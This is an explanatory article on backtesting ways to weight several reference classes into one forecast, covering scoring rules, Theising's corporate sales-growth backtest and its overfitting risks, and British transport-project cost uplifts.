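# Backtesting Ways of Weighting Reference Classes on Questions Whose Answers Are Known

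## What is being tested: several base rates, one forecast, and a score

Reference class forecasting means predicting an uncertain event from the outcomes of similar past cases. Those cases form the reference class, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred among them. If the forecast concerns a quantity, such as a cost or a finishing date, the base rate is the spread of outcomes in the class. Almost any case belongs to several reference classes, and their base rates differ. A weighting scheme is a rule for turning those base rates into one forecast. A backtest applies the rule to past questions, using only the information available at the time, and scores the forecasts against what happened.

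In a 2023 interview excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described how he came to the idea. Around fifty years earlier, he was writing a school textbook with a group at the Hebrew University, and he asked each member to write down how long they would take to finish it. Every answer fell between a year and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the group's curriculum expert how other such groups had fared. The expert, whose own estimate had been in the same range as everyone else's, said that about 40% had never finished and that he could think of none that had taken less than seven or eight years.

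The choice of reference class is not always obvious. For a new film, Kahneman said, it could be the director's earlier films or other films of the same genre, and no single answer is correct. He advised consulting more than one class and thinking further if they disagree. A weighting scheme has to specify how to combine the differing base rates into one forecast.

### One case, many classes

The logician John Venn described the difficulty in the nineteenth century. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (Theising, 2024) recounts his example of a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis). To estimate how long the man will live, one could look at all humans, all males, Englishmen of fifty and over, or all consumptives, and each class has its own life expectancy. In a harder version, Venn supposed that living in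 Madeira harms nine in ten English people but benefits nine in ten consumptives. Both figures can be true, but a consumptive Englishman can't use them to decide whether to go. He needs figures for consumptive English people, which may not exist. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the name "reference class" in 1949.

When one class sits inside another, philosophers' standard answer, according to *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, is to choose the most specific class. The Madeira case is different because neither class contains the other. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, define the problem for a single case as one where the case belongs to two classes, neither inside the other, and the outcome is more frequent in one than in the other. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases* holds that belief should then be some combination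 of the competing figures. A backtest can address the question of which combination to use.

The best-known procedure for using a reference class does not address it. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a technical report that later writers cite by its 1979 publication date, proposed a five-step correction for experts' guesses. Their example is a publisher predicting the sales of a book:

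1. Choose a class of comparable books.
2. Find the average and the spread of sales in that class.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from what is known of this particular book.
4. Judge how well such estimates predict sales, as a correlation ρ between predictions and outcomes.
5. Pull the estimate towards the class average.

The last step has a formula:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

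Suppose the expert guesses 12,000 copies and the class average is 4,000. He has no record from which to calculate ρ, but he estimates that he could correctly pick which of two manuscripts will sell more 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky use 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 as a rough stand-in for ρ. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies, which is the same as giving the guess a weight of 0.6 and the class average a weight of 0.4. The correction is therefore already a kind of weighting scheme, with one base rate and one opinion.

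Kahneman and Tversky's procedure does not cover several base rates. They recognized that a forecaster predicting a book's sales would usually think of more than one class, such as books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. The widest class gives the best estimate of the spread but may be too mixed to compare with the new book. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, though the new book's sales could easily fall outside their range. Kahneman and Tversky leaned towards books on the same topic in this example but gave no rule for choosing. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2022), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, note that the procedure gives no guidance on building the class beyond using similar cases. Kahneman and Tversky also warned that nobody had evaluated the procedure systematically.

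Some practitioners have since stopped looking for a single right reference class. In the forum post *Multitudinous outside views*, a superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) considers reference classes for progress in AI, guesses that a dozen AI researchers would supply at least a dozen more, and recommends using many. A forecaster who uses many classes still has to produce one forecast.

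### Six schemes and a worked example

An invented yes-or-no question has three reference classes that share no cases. The event occurred in 5 of the 50 cases in the first class, 6 of the 20 in the second and 6 of the 10 in the third, so the base rates are 10%, 30% and 60%. The third class is the most like the target case but also the smallest. In the formulas below, there are K classes, class *k* has nₖ cases and xₖ events, its base rate is rₖ = xₖ/nₖ, and p is the forecast.

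The oldest scheme is to pick the single best class and use its base rate, p = rₖ. Here the forecast would be 10%, 30% or 60%, depending on the rule for picking. A common rule is to choose the most specific class with enough cases, which requires a figure for "enough". Theising counts a set as a reference class only if it has at least 20 members. By that standard, the third class drops out and the forecast is 30%. A forecaster who is free to define the classes can also build one to fit a conclusion. *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, a chapter from a forecasting course, cites an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning in 2016. Its author had put Trump in a class of candidates who were good with the media but "could never be president", so none of its members had won. The chapter recommends either using the simplest classes available or averaging over many ways of building them.

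Equal weights are the plainest such average:

p = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) / K

The example gives (10 + 30 + 60)/3 = 33.3%. Statisticians call an average of several probability forecasts, with equal or unequal weights, a linear opinion pool, and *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces the literature on the term back to at least 1961. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out that such an average is exactly right when one of several alternatives applies, nobody knows which, and the weights are the probabilities of each. For base rates, that would mean the target case behaves like a member of one of the three classes, with each equally likely. This assumption is strong but not absurd for a forecaster who has no reason to favor one class over another.

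A third scheme averages the log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (1/K) × Σ ln(rₖ / (1 − rₖ))

The three odds are 1/9, 3/7 and 3/2. Averaging their logarithms and converting back gives the cube root of their product, 0.415, which corresponds to a probability of 29.3%. This is below the plain average because the logarithmic scale stretches out near 0 and 1, giving the 10% class more influence. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, considers this a merit when a very low probability comes from real knowledge, since someone who has looked under a bed and seen no monster deserves more than a third of the weight on whether one is there. But the same property can distort forecasts made from base rates. If the event never occurred in a class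 of eight cases, that class has a base rate of 0% and log-odds of minus infinity, so the combined forecast is 0% whatever the other classes contain. Anyone using this scheme on rare events has to adjust such classes first, for instance by adding one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event to each.

Pooling the cases means merging the classes and taking the base rate of the whole:

p = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

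Pooling the three classes gives 17 events in 80 cases, or 21.3%. Each past case counts equally, so the classes get weights of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The class least like the target gets the largest weight only because it has the most cases.

Similarity weights reverse that. The forecaster judges or measures how close each class is to the target and sets weights that add up to 1:

p = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_Kr_K

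With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 the forecast is 41%. The weights can also attach to single cases. Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, imagine a doctor with a new patient and a file of old ones. The probability of recovery is the total similarity of the patients who recovered divided by the total similarity of all the patients in the file. The formula reduces to pooling if every old patient counts as equally similar, and to the single narrowest class if only exact matches count. Weightings can fall anywhere between these extremes, and the example is one of them. Its class weights make a case in the third class count 12.5 times as much as a case in the first, compared with five times as much under equal class weights. Billot and colleagues derive a general form of the formula mainly from the requirement that beliefs based on two merged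 files lie between the beliefs based on each. They do not say which similarity function to use, and call that an empirical question.

Real classes can be far smaller than these. *Combining forecasts* discusses whether a book would stay in a weekly top three, using classes of five, four and two earlier books with base rates of 20%, 25% and 50% respectively. The largest class was the least similar to the book in question. It proposes taking a weighted average of the base rates from all the classes.

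Performance weights, the last scheme on the list, depend on how well each source forecast on earlier questions. One simple version makes the weight inversely proportional to the source's past error Bₖ:

wₖ = (1/Bₖ) / Σ(1/Bⱼ)

The three classes come with no record of past errors. Such a record would belong to the recipe for building a class (such as "projects in the same country"), because the class itself changes with every question. If the recipes behind the three classes had past errors of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25, the weights would be 0.53, 0.26 and 0.21, and the forecast would be 25.8%. Weights based on short records are noisy, and Neyman notes that plain averaging often beats more elaborate methods because those methods overfit.

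All six schemes give a forecast between the lowest and highest base rates, but the right forecast sometimes lies outside that range. In Neyman's example, two experts each see a coin of unknown bias land heads once, which raises each one's probability of heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 2/3. The combined probability should be 2/3 if they saw the same toss, but 3/4, higher than either expert's, if they saw different tosses. Forecasters correct for this by moving the average further from the starting probability, which they call extremizing. How far to move it depends on how much the sources' evidence overlaps. Reference classes for one target tend to share a good deal of evidence even when they have no cases in common, so averaging is a reasonable place to start.

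### Scoring the forecasts

The score has to depend on the probability itself, because grading forecasts as right or wrong would not distinguish between the combined forecasts in the example. All of them are below 50%, so each would count as a "no". Tammet and colleagues prove more generally that, with two sources, several common rules, including averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds, always fall on the same side of 50% while giving different probabilities.

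The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. Some authors, including Neyman, add the squared gaps for both "yes" and "no", which doubles the score. Neyman also puts a minus sign in front. Published scores can be compared only if they use the same convention.

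The logarithmic score is ln(p) if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it did not. Higher is better, and 0 is perfect, as it is for the Brier score. The logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens scores 1 on the Brier score and minus infinity on the logarithmic score, so a single reference class with no events in it can leave a weighting scheme with an overall score of minus infinity, however good its other forecasts are.

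Both scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what he or she believes. Neyman's example of an improper rule is to pay a weather forecaster the probability she gave to whatever happened. Suppose she believes that sun has a 70% chance, cloud 20% and rain 10%. If she reports those probabilities, she earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 on average. If she reports a 100% chance of sun, she earns 0.70. In a backtest, a rule like this would favour whichever weighting scheme gave the most extreme numbers. The Brier score avoids this problem because, if the true probability is *t*, the expected score of a forecast *p* is (*p* − *t*)² + *t*(1 − *t*), which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *t*.

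Scores for the worked example, for each way the question could turn out:

| Scheme | Forecast | Brier if it happens | Brier if not | Log score if it happens | Log score if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity weights | 41.0% | 0.348 | 0.168 | −0.892 | −0.528 |
| Equal weights | 33.3% | 0.444 | 0.111 | −1.099 | −0.405 |
| Log-odds average | 29.3% | 0.500 | 0.086 | −1.227 | −0.347 |
| Performance weights (invented record) | 25.8% | 0.551 | 0.067 | −1.355 | −0.298 |
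| Pooling the cases | 21.3% | 0.620 | 0.045 | −1.549 | −0.239 |

Similarity weights score best and pooling scores worst if the event happens, and the ranking reverses if it doesn't. Scoring one question therefore shows only which schemes gave higher probabilities, which the forecaster already knew.

More questions help, but slowly. Suppose the true probability is 41%. On any one question, similarity weights then score either 0.096 better or 0.057 worse than equal weights, and their average advantage is only 0.006. That advantage would reach twice its standard error only after about 660 independent questions like this one. Pooling gives a forecast much further from 41%, so about 100 questions would be enough to show that it does worse.

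Roth and Tolbert use the same fact in a philosophical argument. They say data cannot settle which reference class is right for one individual, but when two models often disagree across many predictions, data can show that at least one is inaccurate. The cases on which the models disagree form their own reference class, so one can count how often the event occurred in those cases and compare that frequency with each model's average prediction.

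### The steps of a backtest

1. Fix the schemes. This includes every choice inside them: the similarity weights, the minimum class size, the treatment of classes with no events.
2. Draw the questions by a stated rule, from resolved questions, whose outcomes are known and agreed. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a test of language models, took a stratified sample of 3,000 yes-or-no questions from more than 600,000 resolved markets on the betting site Polymarket.
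3. Give each question a cutoff date, after which no information may enter the forecast.
4. Build the reference classes from cases whose outcomes were known by the cutoff. It is not enough for a case to have begun by then. Theising and colleagues, who forecast company sales *h* years ahead from year *t*, admit a past observation from year *s* only if s + h ≤ t. A three-year forecast made in 2010 can use companies as they stood in 2007, but not in 2008.
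5. Apply every scheme to the same base rates and record the forecasts.
6. Score them. Forecasts of quantities need a different check, on where the actual outcomes fell within the predicted spreads.
7. Compare the schemes question by question.

The last step matters because a scheme tested on easy questions will look better than one tested on hard ones. The tester therefore subtracts one scheme's score from the other's on each question and averages the differences. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* does this for pairs of models and attaches a bootstrap interval, computed by redrawing the questions at random many times, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the average difference varies.

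The rule also has to be scored out-of-sample, on questions that weren't used to choose or fit it. A tester who tries fifty sets of similarity weights and reports the best has fitted the weights to those questions. Knowledge of the outcomes can also leak into the test in less obvious ways, at nearly every step.

### What a scheme has to beat

A Brier score needs a baseline for comparison. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, which is too easy to beat on most sets of questions. If one question in ten resolves "yes", a forecaster who says 10% every time scores 0.09, so a scheme that scores 0.15 on the same questions has done worse than repeating the base rate. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* therefore compares its models with the base rate within each stratum of its questions. A backtest of weighting schemes should calculate that base rate from cases resolved before the cutoff, since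 a real forecaster would not have known how the test questions would resolve.

Theising uses two more baselines that carry over to other subjects. One is the entire set of candidate cases, treated as one class without selecting for similarity. The other is the class that practitioners would use by habit, which for companies is the firm's industry. Any scheme with unequal weights should also be compared with the equal-weight average of the same classes, because a good score could otherwise come from the classes alone.

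## Company sales growth: 67,420 ways of building a reference class

Company sales growth suits a backtest because thousands of companies publish the outcome every year. In 2022, Theising and colleagues tested reference classes built on one characteristic of a company at a time, such as its sales or its profit margin. In 2024, Theising extended the test to classes that combine several characteristics. Both backtests used the same records of 21,808 US companies outside finance and real estate from 1950 to 2019. For each company and year, the task was to forecast inflation-adjusted sales growth over the next one, three, five or ten years.

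The forecast is the full distribution of growth rates in the reference class. If 30% of the companies in the class shrank, the forecast gives the target company a 30% chance of shrinking.

Besides requiring known outcomes, Theising limits how far back the cases in a class may go. For a forecast made in year *t* with a horizon of *h* years and a window of *w* years, the class can include companies as they stood in any year from *t* − *h* − *w* + 1 to *t* − *h*. A three-year forecast made in 2010 with a five-year window therefore uses companies from 2003 to 2007. Theising tried windows of 5, 10, 20 and 30 years. A longer window provides more cases, but the older ones come from an economy that may have worked differently. It also delays the start of the test. With records beginning in 1950, one-year forecasts can start in 1955 with a five-year window but only in 1980 with a 30-year window, so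 schemes with different windows are tested over different periods.

### Union, intersection and rank distance

To build a class on one characteristic, Theising ranks the candidate cases on it and takes those nearest in rank to the target company, usually 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the candidates. This gives one class per characteristic, and there are three ways to combine them. The union keeps every case in at least one class, and the intersection keeps only cases in all of them. The third method adds up each case's distance in rank from the target across all characteristics and keeps the cases with the smallest totals.

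Suppose there are 100 candidates, the target company ranks 50th on both sales and profit margin, and each single class takes the candidates within five ranks of it. Four of the candidates might look like this:

| Candidate | Rank on sales | Rank on margin | In the union? | In the intersection? | Total rank distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51 | 90 | Yes | No | 1 + 40 = 41 |
| B | 58 | 57 | No | No | 8 + 7 = 15 |
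| C | 49 | 52 | Yes | Yes | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| D | 10 | 48 | Yes | No | 40 + 2 = 42 |

A and D are in the union because each is close to the target in one respect, though far from it in the other. B is moderately close in both and is included only by the third method. The intersection, like Venn's class of consumptive English people, is the most specific class available and may contain few or no cases. Rank distance is a crude form of similarity weighting in which each case counts fully or not at all.

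The union pools the cases, except that a case found in two classes counts once. It is also very close to equal weights here, because Theising takes the same number of cases from each class. With K classes of *n* cases each and no overlap, the pooled base rate is (x₁ + … + x_K)/(Kn), which is the average of the K base rates. The overlap can be tiny. For a forecast of 3M's sales, Theising merged three classes, each containing 0.33% of 109,792 candidates, or about 366 cases. The union had 1,074 cases, only about 24 fewer than if the classes had not overlapped. The backtest therefore can't test pooling separately from equal weights. The two methods would give different results if the classes differed in size, as they can with construction projects.

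Theising also tried combining the characteristics into fewer ones before building the classes. Sales, total assets and shareholder equity all rise with the size of a company, so three classes built on them would largely repeat one another. Principal component analysis replaces such variables with a few weighted sums that capture much of the variation among companies. Each sum then serves as a characteristic, with its own ranking and class.

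### Measuring calibration

The Brier score requires a yes-or-no outcome, but a growth rate is a number, so Theising instead calculates where each company's actual growth fell within its reference class. If a class has 20 members, the target company grew by 8%, and 13 of the 20 grew by 8% or less, the company gets a value of 13/20 = 0.65. Statisticians call this the probability integral transform.

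One such value shows little, since even with a perfect forecast a company will sometimes land at 0.65 and sometimes at 0.02. Over many forecasts, the values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of companies below 0.1, half below 0.5, and so on. If far more than half land above 0.5, companies have been growing faster than forecast from their reference classes. If too many land near 0 and 1, the predicted spreads were too narrow.

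The quantile gap turns this into a score. Suppose seven forecasts give the values 0.10, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95. With seven values, the second, fourth and sixth mark the 25%, 50% and 75% points:

| Level | Value expected | Value found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | 0.25 |

All three values are too high, so the classes in this example were too pessimistic. Theising does the same at nine levels (1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 99%) and adds up the gaps. The total is 0 for perfect calibration and cannot exceed 4.5.

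### The results

The best version of each approach scored as follows, with lower numbers better:

| Reference class | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several characteristics, compressed | 0.0045 | 0.0146 | 0.0179 | 0.0275 |
| Several characteristics, uncompressed | 0.0065 | 0.0223 | 0.0230 | 0.0388 |
| One characteristic | 0.0157 | 0.0290 | 0.0320 | 0.0441 |
| All firms | 0.0454 | 0.0924 | 0.1428 | 0.2845 |
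| Size classes | 0.0516 | 0.1028 | 0.1600 | 0.2270 |
| Industry groups | 0.0653 | 0.1423 | 0.2136 | 0.2561 |

Combining characteristics cut the gap by 38% to 71% compared with the best single characteristic. The best combination at one year compressed nine characteristics into three. The nine were sales, total assets, equity, operating margin, three stock-market measures, and the past year's changes in sales and margin. The best single characteristic at one year was the change in operating margin over the previous six years.

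At one year, these gaps are small. Averaged over the nine levels, the winner's error is 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for all firms and 0.7 for industry groups. An investor who took a 90% range from any of these classes would hardly notice the difference. The difference matters more at ten years, when the average error is 0.3 points for the winner and 3.2 for all firms.

Industry and size classes, which practitioners might try first, did worse than no selection at one, three and five years. Theising formed the industry groups from the first two digits of the official industry code. Narrower groups, based on three digits, did not beat them at any horizon. The size classes come from a 2015 report for investors by Michael Mauboussin and Dan Callahan, who sorted companies into ten equal groups by sales and added an eleventh class for the largest 1%. These classes have fixed edges,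 so a company near the top of one group is never compared with slightly larger companies in the next.

At ten years, both industry groups and size classes beat the reference class of all firms. This exception rests on little history because the ten-year versions in the table all use a 30-year window. That leaves only forecasts made between 1989 and 2009, whose outcomes cover just three non-overlapping decades.

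At every horizon, the best combination used union. Theising attributes this to the value of the outside view, another name for reference class forecasting. Members of a union need to resemble the target in only one respect, and according to this explanation, such loose resemblance predicts better than a narrow focus on what makes a company unique.

The evidence that union beats the alternatives is weaker than its repeated first places suggest. At five years, the winner and the runner-up used the same compressed characteristics, window and class size, but differed in how they combined the classes. Union scored 0.0179 and rank distance scored 0.0186. At ten years, the same pairing scored 0.0275 for union and 0.0284 for rank distance. Two other measures of calibration also favored union in both pairs, but the margins were small. Among schemes limited to a window of five or ten years, the best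 ones for five-year and ten-year forecasts used intersection.

The inputs to the union mattered far more. When Theising merged classes for the same nine characteristics as the one-year winner without compressing them first, the best gap was 0.0584, which is worse than using all firms. A likely reason is that several of the characteristics measure size. With a five-year window, a union of classes built on the three stock-market measures had a gap of 0.0199 at one year. Adding total assets raised the gap to 0.0306, adding equity raised it to 0.0323, and adding sales raised it to 0.0377. Under equal weights, three classes that all track size count size three times. A forecaster averaging base rates by hand faces the same problem when several classes are variants of one idea.

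### Calibration without sharpness

A forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. In Theising's data, the middle 95% of one-year growth rates runs from −60% to +206%. A forecaster who gave that range for every company would be right 95% of the time if growth rates kept the same spread. The quantile gap would not penalize the range for being so wide.

If the pattern of growth never changed over time, every rule for choosing classes would score close to zero, even one that grouped companies by the first letter of their names, because the past outcomes in each class would have about the same spread as the later ones. So the score mostly reflects how well past cases match later ones in aggregate. Industry groups may have done badly because industries boom and fade, which would make their past growth a poor guide to their future growth even if knowing a company's industry helps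 a forecaster a good deal at any one time.

For 3M, a large, long-established manufacturer, the winning one-year scheme's 2018 forecast was close to the forecast for any company. It gave 3M an 11.45% chance of increasing its sales by more than 45% in a year and a 7.54% chance of losing more than a quarter of them, compared with 11.58% and 8.70% for all firms and years in the data. Selecting a reference class made more difference at longer horizons. The standard deviation of ten-year growth, excluding the extremes, was 5.85 percentage points in 3M's class and 9.20 across all firms.

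Amazon shows a different weakness. Theising compared its sales growth with its reference classes for forecasts made from 1995 to 2017. Amazon far outgrew its classes in the first three years and stayed near their 75th percentile in most years after that. The class median was therefore too low for Amazon for most of two decades, though Theising takes the result as a sign that the method works, since it correctly identifies Amazon as a strong performer. An overall measure of calibration can't detect that the median is too low for one company if other companies fall short of theirs by as much.

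A measure of this kind may penalize size classes the most. Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd (2016), in *The Base Rate Book*, a collection of base rates for investors, say that choosing a narrower class trades "sample size for specificity". For some questions the trade is plainly worth making. OpenAI projected that its revenue would grow from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or 108% a year. Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), in *Bayes and Base Rates*, looked at 18,897 five-year records of US companies that started with sales of $2–5 billion and found none that had grown that fast. A class of all firms would be a poor substitute, because half the observations in Theising's data have sales below $68 million in 1982–84 dollars, and small companies can multiply their sales more easily. Across all of Theising's cases, 4.42% show growth above 45% a year over five years.

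A base rate of zero still needs adjusting. Mauboussin and Callahan mention two common formulas, 3/N and 1/(N + 2), and conclude that the probability is below 0.1%. With N = 18,897, the formulas give 0.016% and 0.005%. But the records come from only 2,229 companies, and each company's successive five-year periods overlap. With N = 2,229, the first formula gives 0.13%. Morgan Stanley's *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (2026), a follow-up, calls the projected growth highly improbable by historical standards but adds that past results do not make it unachievable.

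Theising gives two reasons for not using a proper scoring rule, which would have rewarded sharpness as well as calibration. First, sales growth is so hard to predict that the main aim was to find any calibrated forecasts. Second, scoring rules compare schemes fairly only on identical sets of forecasts, and more than half of the observations lack a figure for sales growth over the previous ten years. Keeping only the observations with every characteristic would have left a much smaller set, tilted towards companies that had survived a long time.

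That is a fair objection to scoring all the schemes together, but smaller comparisons are still possible. The five-year union and rank-distance schemes used the same characteristics and the same window, so they could have produced forecasts for the same companies in the same years. The continuous ranked probability score would suit such a comparison. It applies the Brier score to the question "will growth be below this threshold?" for every possible threshold and adds up the results. If two forecasts are equally well calibrated, the narrower one gets the better score.

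### The best of 67,420

Theising tested 67,420 schemes at each horizon. Of these, 340 were simple, such as all firms, industry groups and single characteristics. Another 21,780 came from a step-by-step search that kept adding characteristics to the best sets, and 8,100 from combinations of current characteristics, some with past changes added. The remaining 37,200 used compression.

The published winners are the schemes with the lowest gaps across all the forecasts in the backtest, and their reported gaps come from those same forecasts. No later period was set aside to test the final choice. Theising calls the backtest out-of-sample by construction, and in one sense it is, because no reference class contains an outcome from after the forecast date. But earlier results also shaped the searches. The step-by-step search began with the three best single characteristics from the 2022 backtest,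 which used the same companies and years, and the compression stage took some of its sets of characteristics from the winners of the other searches.

*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) illustrates the danger with a stock-market newsletter scam. Each week, the sender tells half the recipients that the market will rise the next week and the other half that it will fall, then keeps writing only to those who got the correct prediction. Starting with 67,420 recipients, the sender would have about one left after sixteen weeks, who would have seen sixteen correct predictions in a row.

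If all the schemes were equally good and their measured scores differed only by independent, normally distributed noise, the best of the 67,420 would be expected to look about 4.3 standard errors better than average. The best of the 37,200 compressed schemes would look about 4.2 standard errors better, while the best of the four all-firms versions, one for each window, would look about one standard error better. Compression therefore has a large advantage over the all-firms class by chance alone, because it has many more versions.

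The actual advantage is much smaller because the schemes are far from independent. Many differ in only one setting and select largely the same cases. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected lead of the best scheme is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9, the lead falls from 4.3 standard errors to about 1.4.

Theising scored each scheme on between 100,000 and 300,000 forecasts. Even a perfectly calibrated scheme would show some gap by chance, averaging about 0.0066 with 100,000 independent forecasts and about 0.0038 with 300,000. The winning one-year score of 0.0045 is within that range, so there is no reason to prefer that scheme to the next two, at 0.0046 and 0.0047, or even to the best uncompressed scheme, at 0.0065.

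Forecasts for the same year are not independent, since a recession hits many companies at once. If there were 3,000 companies a year for 39 years, and the results of any two companies in the same year had a correlation of just 0.02, the 117,000 forecasts would carry only about as much information as 1,900 independent ones. A perfectly calibrated scheme would then show an average gap of about 0.047, slightly more than the 0.0454 scored by the reference class of all firms. Two schemes tested in the same years share much of this noise, so a difference between them can be more reliable than either score alone, but it still needs a significance test. Theising acknowledges that the backtest does not establish whether the differences in calibration are statistically significant.

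White's reality check is a standard way to run such a test. It first calculates each scheme's average advantage over a benchmark and finds the largest. It then redraws the time periods at random, in blocks so that neighboring periods stay together, and recalculates every scheme's advantage. Subtracting each scheme's original advantage from its new one shows how far luck alone can move it, and the tester records the largest of these differences. After many repetitions, the tester counts how often the recorded difference was at least as large as the largest original advantage. Because all schemes face the same redrawn periods, the method accounts for the correlations among them without requiring an estimate of ρ.

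For sales growth, the tester would redraw whole years, with all firms as the benchmark. White's version works with averages of scores for single forecasts, but the quantile gap is not such an average. Corradi and Swanson (2003) use an extension of the method that compares whole distributions, which is closer to what Theising's measure requires. Missing data would again be an obstacle, because the schemes must cover the same periods.

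In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) complain that analysts rarely report how many versions of an investment strategy they tried, so investors can't judge how much of its record is overfitting. Theising reports the number and explains where it came from, so readers can at least make the calculations above. In *Backtest overfitting in financial markets*, Bailey and colleagues (2016) warn that strategies tuned to the quirks of a limited dataset often do poorly on new data.

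The most convincing check would therefore use new data. A tester could choose the best scheme from forecasts whose outcomes were known by 1999 and score it only on later ones. For one-year forecasts with a 30-year window, that would leave almost two decades on each side of 1999. It would hardly work for ten-year forecasts with the same window, because the first was made in 1989 and its outcome wasn't known until 1999.

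These corrections matter much less for the poor results of industry groups and size classes. The search covered eight versions of industry groups, four of size classes and four of all firms, so it gave all firms no advantage. This result is the least open to criticism for picking winners, although it concerns only calibration.

### Companies that disappear

A growth rate can be scored only if the company remains in the records until the end of the forecast period. This applies to both the target companies and the cases in their reference classes. The survivorship rate in the data is 97.25% at one year, 89.61% at three, 76.12% at five and 48.20% at ten. The ten-year forecasts therefore describe how fast a company will grow if it remains in the records for ten years.

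Among the ten-year growth rates in Theising's data, 43.9% are above 5% a year. Multiplying that share by the survivorship rate suggests that about 21% of companies both remained in the records for ten years and grew that fast. An investor who applied the 43.9% figure to a newly chosen company would be ignoring the chance that it leaves the records within ten years. *The Base Rate Book* includes dead companies in most of its data, but a company that died after six years has no ten-year growth rate.

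Counting every disappearance as a failure would also be wrong, since a company can leave the records when a competitor buys it at a high price. A complete forecast would need one base rate for survival, another for acquisition, and a distribution of growth rates for the companies that remain.

Some schemes also exclude companies with short records. A class based on the change in margin over six years can't be used for a company with only three years of records, and the best uncompressed scheme at three years needs ten years of past sales. Tests of these schemes therefore leave out young companies, whose growth may be harder to predict, while tests of the all-firms class include them.

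## Construction and transport projects: narrow classes against broad ones

Theising's forecasts took no account of what each company expected to sell. In construction, forecasters usually keep the planners' own cost estimate and correct it for the errors that planners made on similar projects. The reference class is a set of finished projects, and the outcome of interest is the overrun:

overrun = (actual cost − estimated cost) / estimated cost

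The uplift is the percentage the forecaster adds to the new estimate to allow for such overruns. Its size depends on how much risk of overspending the funder will accept. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) defines the uplift for a probability *p* as the smallest overrun that at least a share *p* of past projects did not exceed.

Suppose ten past road projects had overruns of −5%, 0%, 4%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 45%, 60% and 110%, and planners expect a new road to cost £100 million. Half of the past projects overran by 15% or less, so a budget of £115 million should have a 50% chance of being enough. Eight of the ten overran by 45% or less, so an 80% chance requires £145 million. A 90% chance requires £160 million, based entirely on the second-worst project. If that project had overrun by 90%, the budget would be £190 million.

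Kahneman and Tversky's formula pulled an estimate towards the class average. An uplift multiplies every estimate in the class by the same factor, so if one road's estimate is twice another's before the correction, it is still twice as high afterwards. Apart from allowing for the funder's attitude to risk, the forecaster only chooses which projects belong in the class.

### Britain's official classes

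Bent Flyvbjerg, who introduced the method to transport planning, described Britain's first official uplifts in a 2006 article, *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*. If planners accepted a 50% risk of overrun, a road needed an uplift of 15% and a railway 40%. Cutting the risk to 10% raised the uplifts to 45% and 68%.

The consultancy Oxford Global Projects revised the figures for the Department for Transport in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). The road class grew from 172 projects to 977, and its 50% uplift rose only from 15% to 16%. The rail class grew from 46 to 355, and its 50% uplift fell from 40% to 19%. A railway estimated at £1 billion would have needed a budget of £1.4 billion under the old class but £1.19 billion under the new one. The mix of projects changed as well as the number, so sampling error may explain only part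 of the fall.

For most types of project, the department could also use a narrower class of British projects. These are the uplifts at the final stage of approval (the world classes include the British projects):

| Type | Projects, world | 50% uplift | 80% uplift | Projects, UK | 50% uplift | 80% uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 355 | 19% | 60% | 18 | 12% | 68% |
| Roads | 977 | 16% | 47% | 202 | 18% | 37% |
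| Bridges and tunnels | 117 | 20% | 62% | 6 | 51% | 107% |
| Buildings | 149 | 13% | 84% | 25 | 11% | 42% |

Oxford Global Projects considered a class of fewer than 20 projects too small, the same minimum that Theising used for companies, and recommended using the world figures instead. It decided whether to split larger classes mainly by significance tests. Overruns on British and foreign roads did not differ clearly in its main test (p = 0.08) but did in three others (p ≤ 0.001), so it recommended a separate class for British road costs. It kept bridges and tunnels together because their overruns did not differ significantly (p = 0.40).

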